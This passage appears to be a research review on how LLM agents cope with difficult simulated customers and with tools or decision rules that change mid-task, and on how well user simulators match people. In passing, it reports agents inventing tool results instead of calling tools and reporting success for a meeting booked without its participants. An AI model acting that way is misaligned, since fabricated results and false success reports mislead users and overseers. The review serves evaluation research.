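Unrelated chat reduced the success rate the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative rate across the ten rows. Impatience reduced it by 10.6% on the same measure. One of the apparent gains, GPT-4.1-nano's 113.1% of its cooperative rate with impatient customers, is probably noise. The rise from 23.6% to 26.7% is about one standard error if all the runs are independent, and it looks large in relative terms only because the base rate is so low.

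With unavailable-service customers on MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30b-a3b kept 97.7% of its success rate, while the much larger Qwen3-235b-a22b kept 80.2%. Shim and colleagues trace the larger model's loss to a sharp rise in how often it invented tool results instead of calling the tool. With each of the other three customers on MultiWOZ, the smaller model kept less of its success rate than the larger one. Even with unavailable-service customers, it completed fewer tasks, 47.2% against 62.4%.

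All five models apologised much more to impatient customers. Repeated apologies use up steps in a conversation limited to 30, and they can provoke more anger. Among the two Qwen models and Llama, those that apologised more also lost more. These agents changed their behaviour in response to evidence about the customer, but this doesn't count as adaptation because it didn't improve the result.

The effect of a user trait also depends on the environment. On MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how the tools work, fragmentary user messages led them to call tools with parameters that don't exist. This error almost never occurred on τ-bench, where the agent's instructions include the tool documentation from the start.

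In another experiment, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, only on MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative customers, so they knew what it had practised on. It scored 91.6% with cooperative customers but 61.2% with those who requested unavailable services. When they trained it on equal shares of the four difficult behaviours instead, its score on unavailable-service requests rose to 85.7%. As with the simulated robots, the agent improved under variation it had seen in training. However, the training and test conversations came from the same simulator, so some of the gain may come from learning that simulator's patterns.

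### Anger, impatience and vagueness in combination

Real customers can be difficult in several ways at once. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a customer-support benchmark for home appliances and furniture, tested customers with all eight combinations of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. Qwen-Max played the customer and GPT-4o was the agent. The last column of the table adds up the separate effects of each customer's traits, which is the expected change if the traits don't interact.

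| Customer | Success (%) | Change (points) | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient, clear | 58.3 | – | – |
| Angry | 55.0 | −3.3 | – |
| Impatient | 48.1 | −10.2 | – |
| Vague | 45.0 | −13.3 | – |
| Angry and impatient | 46.6 | −11.7 | −13.5 |
| Angry and vague | 45.0 | −13.3 | −16.6 |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0 | −13.3 | −23.5 |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0 | −18.3 | −26.8 |

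Every combination of traits lowered the agent's performance by less than the sum of the drops from each trait alone. An impatient and vague customer was no harder than one who was only vague, perhaps because both traits made the agent fail the same tasks. Shim and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, where chat alone lowered performance by 3.4 points and fragmentary messages alone by 4.5, but the two together lowered it by 16.6. Single-trait tests therefore can't predict how an agent will cope with a customer who has several traits.

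The ECom-Bench figures come from only 20 tasks. If each task ran three times, as the published reliability scores suggest, the 3.3-point difference for anger amounts to two runs out of 60. On the stricter measure, which requires success in all three runs, the success rate was higher with angry, vague customers (30%) than with calm, vague ones (20%), a difference of two tasks. Wang and colleagues chose these 20 tasks because personas affected them strongly, so the average effect over all 53 tasks in the benchmark is probably smaller. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same customer-support task, but that experiment had only 19 conversations over five tasks.

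The impatience result is also hard to interpret because, as Wang and colleagues explain, impatient customers left before giving the agent the information it needed. Some of the 10.2 points may therefore come from tasks that no agent could have completed. Shim and colleagues' safeguards are meant to remove this problem.

### Whether the simulated trait is the intended one

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* that slightly more impatient, incoherent or sceptical customers can cause sharp drops in agents' performance. All these results are labelled by customer trait, and the labels are accurate only if the language model playing the customer displays that trait.

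Prompting a simulated customer to be difficult may not be enough to make it so. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5-mini to play customers who reveal information gradually, vary their tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Compared with the standard τ-bench customer on 50 tasks, the share of messages with emotional wording fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, even though they had told the model to show more frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human participants. The share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. If a tester had called this the "frustrated customer" regime, any change in the agent's score would have been caused by something other than increased frustration.

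The strength of a trait also depends on how the tester produces it. Shim and colleagues compared their simulator with one that relied only on a prompt describing the difficult behaviours. When the simulated customer both chatted and wrote in fragments, GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ fell from 93.5% to 87.6% with the prompt-only simulator, and from 92.7% to 76.1% with theirs. Nine annotators judged their simulator more realistic in about 70% of comparisons, but this result doesn't show how close either simulator is to a real customer.

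Reading the conversations may not show whether a simulated customer has the intended trait either, because a customer can sound impatient and still wait politely through every delay. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 2,460 tasks to check whether their actions matched an assigned persona. Dialogue did not reliably show whether a model acted in keeping with its persona, and a model that did so in one kind of interaction often failed to in another.

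Even when a simulated user shows a trait, the trait can also have a different effect than it has in people. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ran the same scenarios in 2,000 simulations and with 290 human participants. In simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest effects; agreeable candidates, for example, secured worse terms. Among people, personality mattered much less than the AI's characteristics, especially whether it showed its reasoning. This contrast is only suggestive, because the experimenters could assign personalities to simulated candidates but not to people. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, which makes any effect of that trait harder to detect, and the statistical method gives no significance tests for individual effects.

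### Simulated customers and human ones

Two 2026 studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The researchers first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then picked three tasks at each of six success levels, from 0% to 100%. Each participant played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

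The agent's average success rate with simulated customers over the six levels is 50% by design. Its average with American participants was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the gaps at individual levels were larger and went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The weighted average gap across the levels was 15.1 points.

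Some of this gap would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then seem easier with human customers. This explains the fall from 60% to 39% less convincingly, although that level also has only three tasks.

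The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference is about as large as the average effect of vagueness in ECom-Bench. Comparisons of dispositions normally keep the customer model fixed, so the difference doesn't bias them directly, but the size of a trait's effect may depend on which model acts it out.

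Seshadri and colleagues also found that, with real customers, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference was statistically significant after they allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and human results was also larger for the second group, at 20.3 points against 11.7. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed the difference between the two groups.

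In a larger study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people act as customers across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and ran 31 simulators against the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, at rates of up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attributed these lower rates to the models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to realism.

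Most simulators may be easier than people because they write longer, more polite messages. Asked for a name and postcode, one participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Across the tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. On an overall index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

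Neither study observed real customers. The participants played a role and had no refund of their own at stake, so they may have been calmer or less careful than real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the lower success rate with people therefore comes from misunderstandings and skipped instructions, which an agent can't always repair.

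The database check is an imperfect standard as well. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to have been successful. Some of these participants may have been unable to see an error, such as a refund to the wrong card, but τ-bench also has known faults in its tasks and scoring. Using the same tasks for people and simulators keeps the comparison fair, but the absolute success rates may still be wrong.

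### An audit that found few errors

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended τ-bench to a bank's customer service, with 97 tasks and GPT-5.2 as the customer. In an audit of 194 conversations, two per task, two annotators with customer-service expertise labelled every customer message and found critical errors by the customer in only four conversations (2.1%).

A critical error here is one that could make even a perfect agent fail, such as inventing identity details, contradicting an earlier requirement or pursuing a different goal. The audit is good evidence that the simulated customers rarely made tasks impossible, so failures can usually be attributed to the agent. The audit doesn't measure whether the customers resemble people. A customer who volunteers every detail in polite, complete sentences makes no critical errors but is unlike most participants in the two human studies.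 Shi and colleagues note that their simulated customers lack many human characteristics, including varied expertise, colloquial language and ambiguous wording.

The two aims can conflict. People misread instructions and forget what they were supposed to ask for, so a simulator that copied them faithfully would probably do worse in this audit. A low error rate matters when comparing two dispositions because it keeps the request the same in both regimes. Only a comparison with people can show whether the measured effect would also appear with human customers.

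### Testing the simulators

Researchers have proposed several sets of measures for judging simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested these measures by replaying real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on products such as web apps and documents. They replayed each session with a simulated user, then again with a deliberate fault in the simulated user, keeping the opening request, files and agent the same. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. A set of measures detected a fault if at least one measure scored the faulty replays reliably lower.

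Of three earlier sets of measures, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None detected favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work. A simulator chosen for high scores on these measures could therefore be too easily satisfied, which would make weak agents look better.

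Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the measures, and detection was sometimes weak. Their measures of how users behave as a group missed early stopping because the normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting them short made their statistics look more human. Another measure, of whether the user kept to the original requirements, detected early stopping but favoured the normal replay in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. In ECom-Bench, impatient users also stopped early and left the agent without information it needed, so a simulated customer who leaves too soon can make the task impossible while looking more realistic.

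Finally, they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every measure. SimulatorArena's simulator produced the ranking of agents closest to the one based on real users' reactions, while their own behaved most like real users, both as a group and individually. A tester may therefore need one simulator to rank agents and another to measure how much a customer's impatience worsens the agents' performance.

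## Tools that become unreliable without notice

Psychologists introduced the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in the 1940s. A person matches cards to four key cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether each match was right, and has to infer from new errors that the rule has changed. Keeping to the old rule is called perseveration. *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* traces the test's clinical success to Brenda Milner's observation that perseveration was much stronger in patients who had large parts of their frontal lobes removed than in patients who had tissue removed further back in the brain.

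*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with software tools. Several groups of tools can do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The hidden parameter is which group works, and it changes during a session without notice. The user's goal stays the same throughout, unlike in tests that change the payoff rule.

### Interchangeable tools and a branching schedule

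In the main experiment, the agent arranges meetings. A typical request is for a 75-minute meeting between Hiroshi and Lena on a Tuesday morning, and the agent has to find a free slot and draft a message without sending it. It has fifteen tools for looking up slots, in three groups of five (A, B and C). All fifteen take the same inputs and return results in the same form. They differ only in their names and short descriptions, which Ye worded neutrally to avoid favouring any group. The order of the tools varies between runs in case an agent prefers whichever comes first.

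A call to a tool outside the working group returns a failure message with no explanation. The agent has a text file for each group that lists the group's five tools, so after one or two failures it could infer that the whole group has stopped working. A short fixed program decides whether each call succeeds, so the tester controls the hidden parameter exactly, which is hard to do with a simulated customer's temper.

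Each run begins with 40 requests. Group A works for the first 15 and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways from the same point:

- In the *return* branch, group A works again.
- In the *new-group* branch, group C works for the first time.
- In the *control* branch, group B keeps working.

Each branch lasts 25 requests. The return and new-group branches then split again in the same three ways for a final 25 requests, which gives nine endpoints. Most models went through this with 16 different starting histories.

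### Why the branches share a history

The three branches are matched scenarios that share the agent's past calls and their results. Separate runs with and without a change would be a weaker comparison, because they could already differ before the change. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked at 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 22.5% of the model-task pairs with all three runs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Small differences also grew, because after a call to a tool that most successful runs didn't use, the chance that the next call would also be to such a tool rose by 22.7 percentage points.

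In Ye's test, the agent might have settled on group B by request 40 in one run but still have been using group A in another. If only the second run then included the change to C, its low score would partly reflect the agent's existing habit of using A. Branches from one saved session all start with the same habit.

The control branch also accounts for the passage of time. An agent may become more erratic over a long session even if its tools keep working, and someone comparing only the scores before and after a change would mistake this for an effect of the change.

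Sharing a history between runs, like sharing a seed, doesn't remove the model's own randomness. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) branch programming sessions in the same way and note the same limitation. Branches from one history also share its early choices, so 16 histories with nine endpoints each don't give 144 independent results.

### Three scores for the same behaviour

*Target share* is the fraction of an agent's calls to the three groups that go to the one that works. Ye calculates it separately for each 25-request stretch after a scheduled boundary. *Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of these shares along the path to an endpoint:

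$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the target share after boundary $k$. If someone picked one call at random from each stretch, $\Phi$ would be the probability that all of them went to the working group. The first stretch is the one after the change from A to B, so the control branch also includes one real change.

*Task completion* is the fraction of requests for which the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the message. Failed calls don't count against the agent.

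Set-shifting accuracy is only comparable between endpoints with the same number of boundaries, because it can fall as boundaries are added even if the agent's behaviour does not change. An agent that responds to every request with one call to the working group and one to another group completes every task and always has a target share of 0.5, but its accuracy is 0.5 after one boundary, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three. Ye's data show the same effect. In the return branch, MiMo-V2.5 had a target share of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.33. When group A kept working for another 25 requests, the model's target share was still 0.80, but its accuracy fell to 0.26.

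The product has the advantage of staying low for an agent that never leaves group A. Such an agent will have a high target share when A starts working again, even if it never noticed a change, but its near-zero share while B was working keeps the product low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed this pattern in a smaller replication with different agent software. Its target share was 0.81 while A was working, 0.20 for B, 0.20 for C, and 0.89 when A was working again. The last figure alone would look like a successful readjustment.

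### What happened after the changes

The table gives average results for two models at the first split. The accuracy column includes 95% intervals, and the target shares cover the 25 requests after the split.

| Model and branch | Target share | Set-shifting accuracy | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, control | 0.86 | 0.82 ± 0.16 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, return | 0.53 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 69% |
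| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new group | 0.40 | 0.38 ± 0.17 | 68% |
| MiMo-V2.5, control | 0.44 | 0.26 ± 0.16 | 99% |
| MiMo-V2.5, return | 0.80 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5, new group | 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 50% |

Each change roughly halved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy (p < 0.001 for both in paired tests). Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In the new-group branch, the target share was at least 0.8 in five of the 16 runs and 0.2 or less in four.

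In one unsuccessful run, the agent was still calling group A at request 41, though A had not worked since request 15. Its lookups failed, so it took an afternoon time from the output of a time-zone tool and drafted the message, although the user had asked for a morning time. It kept calling group A for the rest of the branch.

MiMo-V2.5 had a higher target share after the return to A than in the control, but this does not indicate adaptation because the model had never fully moved from A to B. A more serious problem is that it completed only half of the requests in the new group.

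GPT-5.5 scored only 0.28 in the control while completing nearly all its tasks. About half its calls in that branch went to the working group. Multiplying its share of 0.52 in each of two stretches gives 0.27, so extra calls to other groups account for nearly all of the low score. In the new-group branch, its target share was 0.25 and it completed 87% of requests, so it sometimes missed the working group altogether. Claude Opus 4.8 is a clearer case of an agent making extra calls but still completing its requests, though the data come from only six runs. After a change to a new group, its target share was 0.34, about what an agent would score by trying one tool from every group each time, and it completed 99% of requests.

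These extra calls are not perseveration in the card-sorting sense, which requires a person to have adopted the old rule first. Ye counted an agent as having adopted group B if it sent at least 80% of its calls there over the last five requests before the split. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met this standard in 12 of 16 histories. Whenever it then missed group C in those runs, it went back to B, as a perseverating patient would. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only two histories.

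### Inability or an unstated objective

Nobody told the agents to avoid failed calls. The user asked for a meeting proposal, and trying several tools is a reasonable way to get one if calls carry no penalty. The closest thing to an instruction was a line in the agent software's default prompt to keep exploration targeted and efficient. A low accuracy score may therefore mean that an agent can't tell which group works, or only that it has no reason to use that group alone.

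This doubt is weaker for the card test because a player can choose only one card at a time. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave a version of it to ten language models. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of eleven human participants. These were different models from Ye's, but the result makes it less likely that language models are generally unable to follow a changing rule.

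Ye also varied what the tool descriptions implied about the objective. In one set of tasks, the agent diagnoses faults in a software service using four groups of monitoring tools. One version of the descriptions presents the groups as complementary, with all of them needed for a complete view. The other presents them as competing providers, any of which would be enough. Across two kinds of task and two models, accuracy was higher with the competing descriptions in 26 of 32 matched pairs. With the complementary descriptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.021 on the monitoring tasks. This is close to the $(1/4)^3$, or about 0.016, that an agent would score if it followed the descriptions and called one tool from each of the four groups every time.

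The most direct test was a prompt that told agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups as soon as it failed. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86. The 0.14 is an average over all nine endpoints, so it isn't comparable with the 0.28 in the control. An agent that made one lookup per request and wasted one or two calls after each change would score between about 0.79 and 0.96, depending on the endpoint, so 0.86 leaves little room for improvement. GPT-5.5 can evidently detect the changes and find the working group.

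The prompt also told agents not to mix groups within a request, which complicates the result because it raises the target share of any agent that was already calling the right group along with others. And because the prompt supplied the whole strategy, the rise shows that GPT-5.5 can carry it out, but not that it would have come up with it. Giving agents only the objective, for example by telling them that each failed call costs money, would separate these two abilities.

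The same prompt hardly changed MiMo-V2.5's accuracy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". GPT-5.5 meets that standard here, but there is no evidence that MiMo-V2.5 does. However, a prompt's lack of effect is weak evidence of inability, because the prompt may not have got the model to "try".

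### When the agent is able and the objective is clear

Ye put the prompt in the agent's general instructions, where instructions can fail even when the agent is able to follow them. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with tools that change without returning an error. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". On the next request, the agent uses "attendees" again. The service accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, and the agent reports success for a meeting with no participants.

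Agents based on six models each did the same final task in one of three conditions: after a first task on the current version of the tool, after a first task on the other version, or with no first task. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26–49%. Agents with experience copied their earlier call and rarely checked whether it still applied. Inability does not explain the drop, because agents without experience could do the tasks. Nor does an unstated objective, because a meeting without its participants is not what the user asked for.

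An update notice together with a version number in the tool descriptions raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agents in the system prompt to check the documentation before writing lowered success to 29%, because they followed the instruction in the first task but almost never in the second. Placing the same instruction next to the final request raised success to 99%. Ye's prompt might therefore have worked better on MiMo-V2.5 if it had come with each request.

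The placement of failure messages may matter too. Ye made the messages more informative by describing a tool as temporarily unavailable. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed, though only four or five runs per model used the new messages. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) instead moved the error from the tool's reply to a separate note from the software that runs the agent. Five of the six models tested had often failed to retry after a temporary error, but with the note they almost always took the right next step.

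Newer models still struggle with such changes. Huang and colleagues tested 17 coding agents on branched sessions in which something relevant to the task changed partway through. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67.35% of unchanged branches and 24.79% of changed ones. When the change affected a tool or the agent's session with it, no system ever succeeded in both branches.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the changed branches have to pass extra checks. In one such branch, the agent's code passed the original tests, but the attempt counted as a failure, partly because the agent had not rechecked a source after its last edit. Some users would accept that code. The agents' history also seems to matter, as it does in *Experience Rot*. In a follow-up with five of the systems, Huang and colleagues announced the change, showed the agent the current state and then deleted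 the conversation from before the change. For four of the five systems, the deletion helped most. All three steps together raised the rate of success in both branches by 6 to 9 points, to only 11–18%.

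## Decision rules that change during a task

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight language models learn the rule that sets payoffs and notice when it changes. After a change, every action still works, and the only sign is that familiar choices earn less. In Ye's test, by contrast, when a tool stops working, the next call to it fails.

### One episode

In one task, the agent supervises a production line and decides what to do about a work order. It has four actions, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence within the line, authorise overtime, or move the order to another line. Each case lists eight numbers, such as the remaining labour hours and the trend in hourly output. A hidden rule combines only three of them into a score, which determines what each action earns.

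The prompt describes four families of rules but does not identify which one the rule belongs to. An additive rule takes a weighted sum of the fields, so a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. The result of a conjunctive rule depends on the weakest condition, while a disjunctive rule depends on the strongest. A lexicographic rule checks the fields in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive one.

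An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may use up to 16 probes without penalty. Probes are invented cases for which it learns the payoff of all four actions. After answering a batch, the agent learns only what its own choices earned. The software then deletes the cases and choices from the agent's history but keeps the payoffs. The agent can tell from these payoffs that something is wrong, but it needs probes to find out what.

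After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. Another field replaces one of the relevant fields, the effect of a second field reverses, and the third field and the rule family stay the same. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its total payoff, warns that the rule may change, and suggests considering more probes if a batch scores much worse than earlier ones. If an agent fails, an unstated objective is therefore a less likely explanation than in Ye's test.

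The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. Each field runs from −1 to 1, and the score $s$ is a plain average. The case has labour hours of 0.2, an output trend of −0.8, an expected machine recovery time of 0.8 and a forecast machine downtime of −0.6. Under the old rule, a falling output trend calls for stronger intervention and recovery time matters. Under the new rule, a rising trend calls for stronger intervention and forecast downtime replaces recovery time:

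$$s_{\text{old}} = \frac{0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} = 0.6, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.2 - 0.8 - 0.6}{3} = -0.4 .$$

The benchmark gives each action $k$ an anchor $c_k$ (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75) and pays more the closer the score is to the anchor:

$$u_k(s) = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4\,e^{-8(s-c_k)^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-8(s-c_j)^2}} - 1\right).$$

| Rule | Keep sequence | Resequence | Overtime | Move order |
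|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ($s = 0.6$) | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| New ($s = -0.4$) | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.30 | −0.33 |

Moving the order has gone from the best choice to the worst. Discovering only one of the two changes doesn't help an agent in this case. An agent that discovers only the replacement calculates a score of 0.13, and one that discovers only the reversal calculates 0.07. Both choose overtime and lose 0.30.

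### Calibrated accuracy

Wang and colleagues report *calibrated accuracy*, which gives random choice a score of 0 and the best policy a score of 100%. For each case, they place the payoff of the chosen action on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. Let $\bar p$ be the agent's average on this scale and $\bar b$ the average for random choice. Then

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}.$$

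Under the old rule in the illustration, overtime is worth 0.45 on this scale and a random choice 0.36, so overtime would score about 14% on that case alone. A near miss therefore earns some credit, and an agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar rescaling for combining benchmarks of different difficulty, with random guessing at 0 and the maximum at 100.

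### Four settings

In the default setting, the rule changes and the agent decides whether to probe. A second setting keeps the first rule throughout, a third supplies informative evidence that the agent would otherwise have to find, and a fourth forces the agent to probe. Each of the last three changes only one feature of the default, a different one in each case. Wang and colleagues compare each with the default over 256 matched episodes per model. No setting combines supplied evidence with an unchanging rule, so the results can't show whether the benefits of the two would add up.

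The table gives calibrated accuracy in percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash ran only in the default setting.

| Model | Default | No change | Evidence supplied | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
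| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

Stronger models than these were available. Sol and Luna are OpenAI's mid-priced and cheaper models, and both are less capable than GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier the same month (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

Removing the rule change raised the score by 6.2 points on average, and supplying evidence raised it by 9.4. These averages exclude Gemini and Qwen3.5-9B, and adding Qwen3.5-9B makes them 5.3 and 10.3. The rule change also affects the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beats GPT-6 Sol by 5 points when the rule stays the same but trails it by 9 when the rule changes.

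Supplying evidence seems to have helped agents use the rules but not detect the change. In each episode, the agents reported which fields mattered and in which direction, once before the change and again at the end. Wang and colleagues scored how well the differences between the two reports matched the real change. With supplied evidence, this recognition score went from 47.6% to 44.4% for GPT-6 Sol, from 44.5% to 43.7% for DeepSeek, and from 25.9% to 13.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, the only model whose accuracy also fell. Qwen almost stopped repeating old probes, so it may have relied on evidence that was no longer valid.

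Forced probing did not improve accuracy on average. In the models other than GPT-6 Sol, it raised the mean number of different probes from 33.9 to 53.8 but changed accuracy little. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing informative probes is probably the bottleneck, though they did not measure how informative the probes were.

The overall score depends heavily on how well an agent learns the first rule. The designers chose the later cases so that the rule change alters the best action in half of them. An agent that mastered the first rule but never noticed the change would still be right in the other half. If its wrong choices did as well as random ones, it would score 100% before the change and 50% after it, or about 75% overall, which is higher than any of the eight models scored.

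### Recovery after the change

A *recovery curve* shows accuracy batch by batch, with all episodes aligned at the change. For the six models clearly above chance, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. Over the last two batches, these models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. They had only five to seven batches in which to recover, so they might recover further with more.

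An agent's earlier level is also a questionable target, because the second rule may be harder than the first. Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, avoid this problem by running the same learning algorithm three times: on data from the first source only, on data from the second only, and on a stream that moves from the first to the second. Full recovery means reaching the level the algorithm attains when it learns from the second source from the start. They measure the length of the recovery phase as

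$$\frac{t_2 - t_1}{T},$$

where $t_1$ is the time at which performance falls below 95% of the first curve, $t_2$ the time at which it reaches 95% of the second, and $T$ the length of the stream. They also report the largest relative loss, measured against the lower of the two single-source curves at each moment.

AdaExploreBench has no run in which the second rule applies from the start. Suppose an agent reaches 70% under the first rule and would reach only 60% under the second with the same amount of practice. If it ends at 60% after the change, it has recovered fully, even though its score is still 10 points below the earlier level. AdaExploreBench limits such differences in difficulty by requiring each action to be best in 15% to 35% of cases under both rules, but a rule that meets this requirement can still be hard to discover.

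### Models with little to lose

Removing the rule change raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.6 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 0.1, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two models had learned so little of the first rule that changing it could hardly lower their scores. As with the A3C agents in rock, paper, scissors, their steady scores are therefore not evidence of robustness.

This is a *floor effect*, in which scores that start near the bottom of the scale have little room to fall. Psychologists face the same problem. According to *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory studies, researchers may underestimate forgetting when a test is so hard that scores are already at their lowest. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* reports that a learning rate could not be computed for 32 of 100 participants in one task, because the calculation assumes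 that a person does better than chance.

Wang and colleagues exclude the weakest models from the 26.9-point average but include Llama-3.1-8B in the 6.2-point average. Without the two weakest models, removing the change raises scores by an average of 7.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B's score more than doubled when it was given evidence, so its low score does not mean it could not use evidence.

### The puzzle of GPT-6 Sol

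GPT-6 Sol scored well above the floor, and it is one of the six models whose scores fell significantly at the change and did not return to their earlier level. Yet removing the change raised its score by only 0.6 points (p = 0.889), less than expected if the change did lasting damage.

The two results can both be true, because the recovery curve compares late batches with earlier ones in the same setting, while the 0.6-point gap compares whole episodes in two settings. But the settings are identical until the change, which comes halfway through on average, so accuracy in the second half can differ between them by only about 1.2 points. If GPT-6 Sol stayed at least 6.9 points below its earlier level after the change, its accuracy in the no-change setting must also have been nearly 6 points below that level in the second half, even though the rule stayed the same.

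Chance could account for some of this. GPT-6 Sol's 4.7-point gain from supplied evidence had a p-value of 0.004, which suggests a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. The true loss from the change could then be almost 4 points over the whole episode. A steady loss of 6.9 points in the second half would lower the episode average by about 3.5 points, which is just within that limit. A drop of 26.9 points that shrank evenly to 6.9 would lower the average by more than 8 points, which is well beyond it.

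GPT-6 Sol may also get worse late in an episode for other reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long history may have harmed Llama-3.1-8B, which fell to 1.3% in the final batch. The selection of later cases could also matter. For six other models, drawing the cases at random changed the no-change score by at most 2.1 points, but the appendix does not include this check for GPT-6 Sol. It also lacks batch-by-batch results for the no-change setting. Those results would separate the effect of the change from the effect of time, as Ye's control branch does. The published figures are consistent only if GPT-6 Sol's lasting loss was small or its accuracy also declined without a change.

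### Replaced fields and reversed ones

Across all eight models, the agents identified in their reports 33.5% of the fields that had dropped out of the rule or entered it, but only 10.8% of the reversals. A reversal is harder to get right under this scoring because the agent must report the correct direction both before and after the change.

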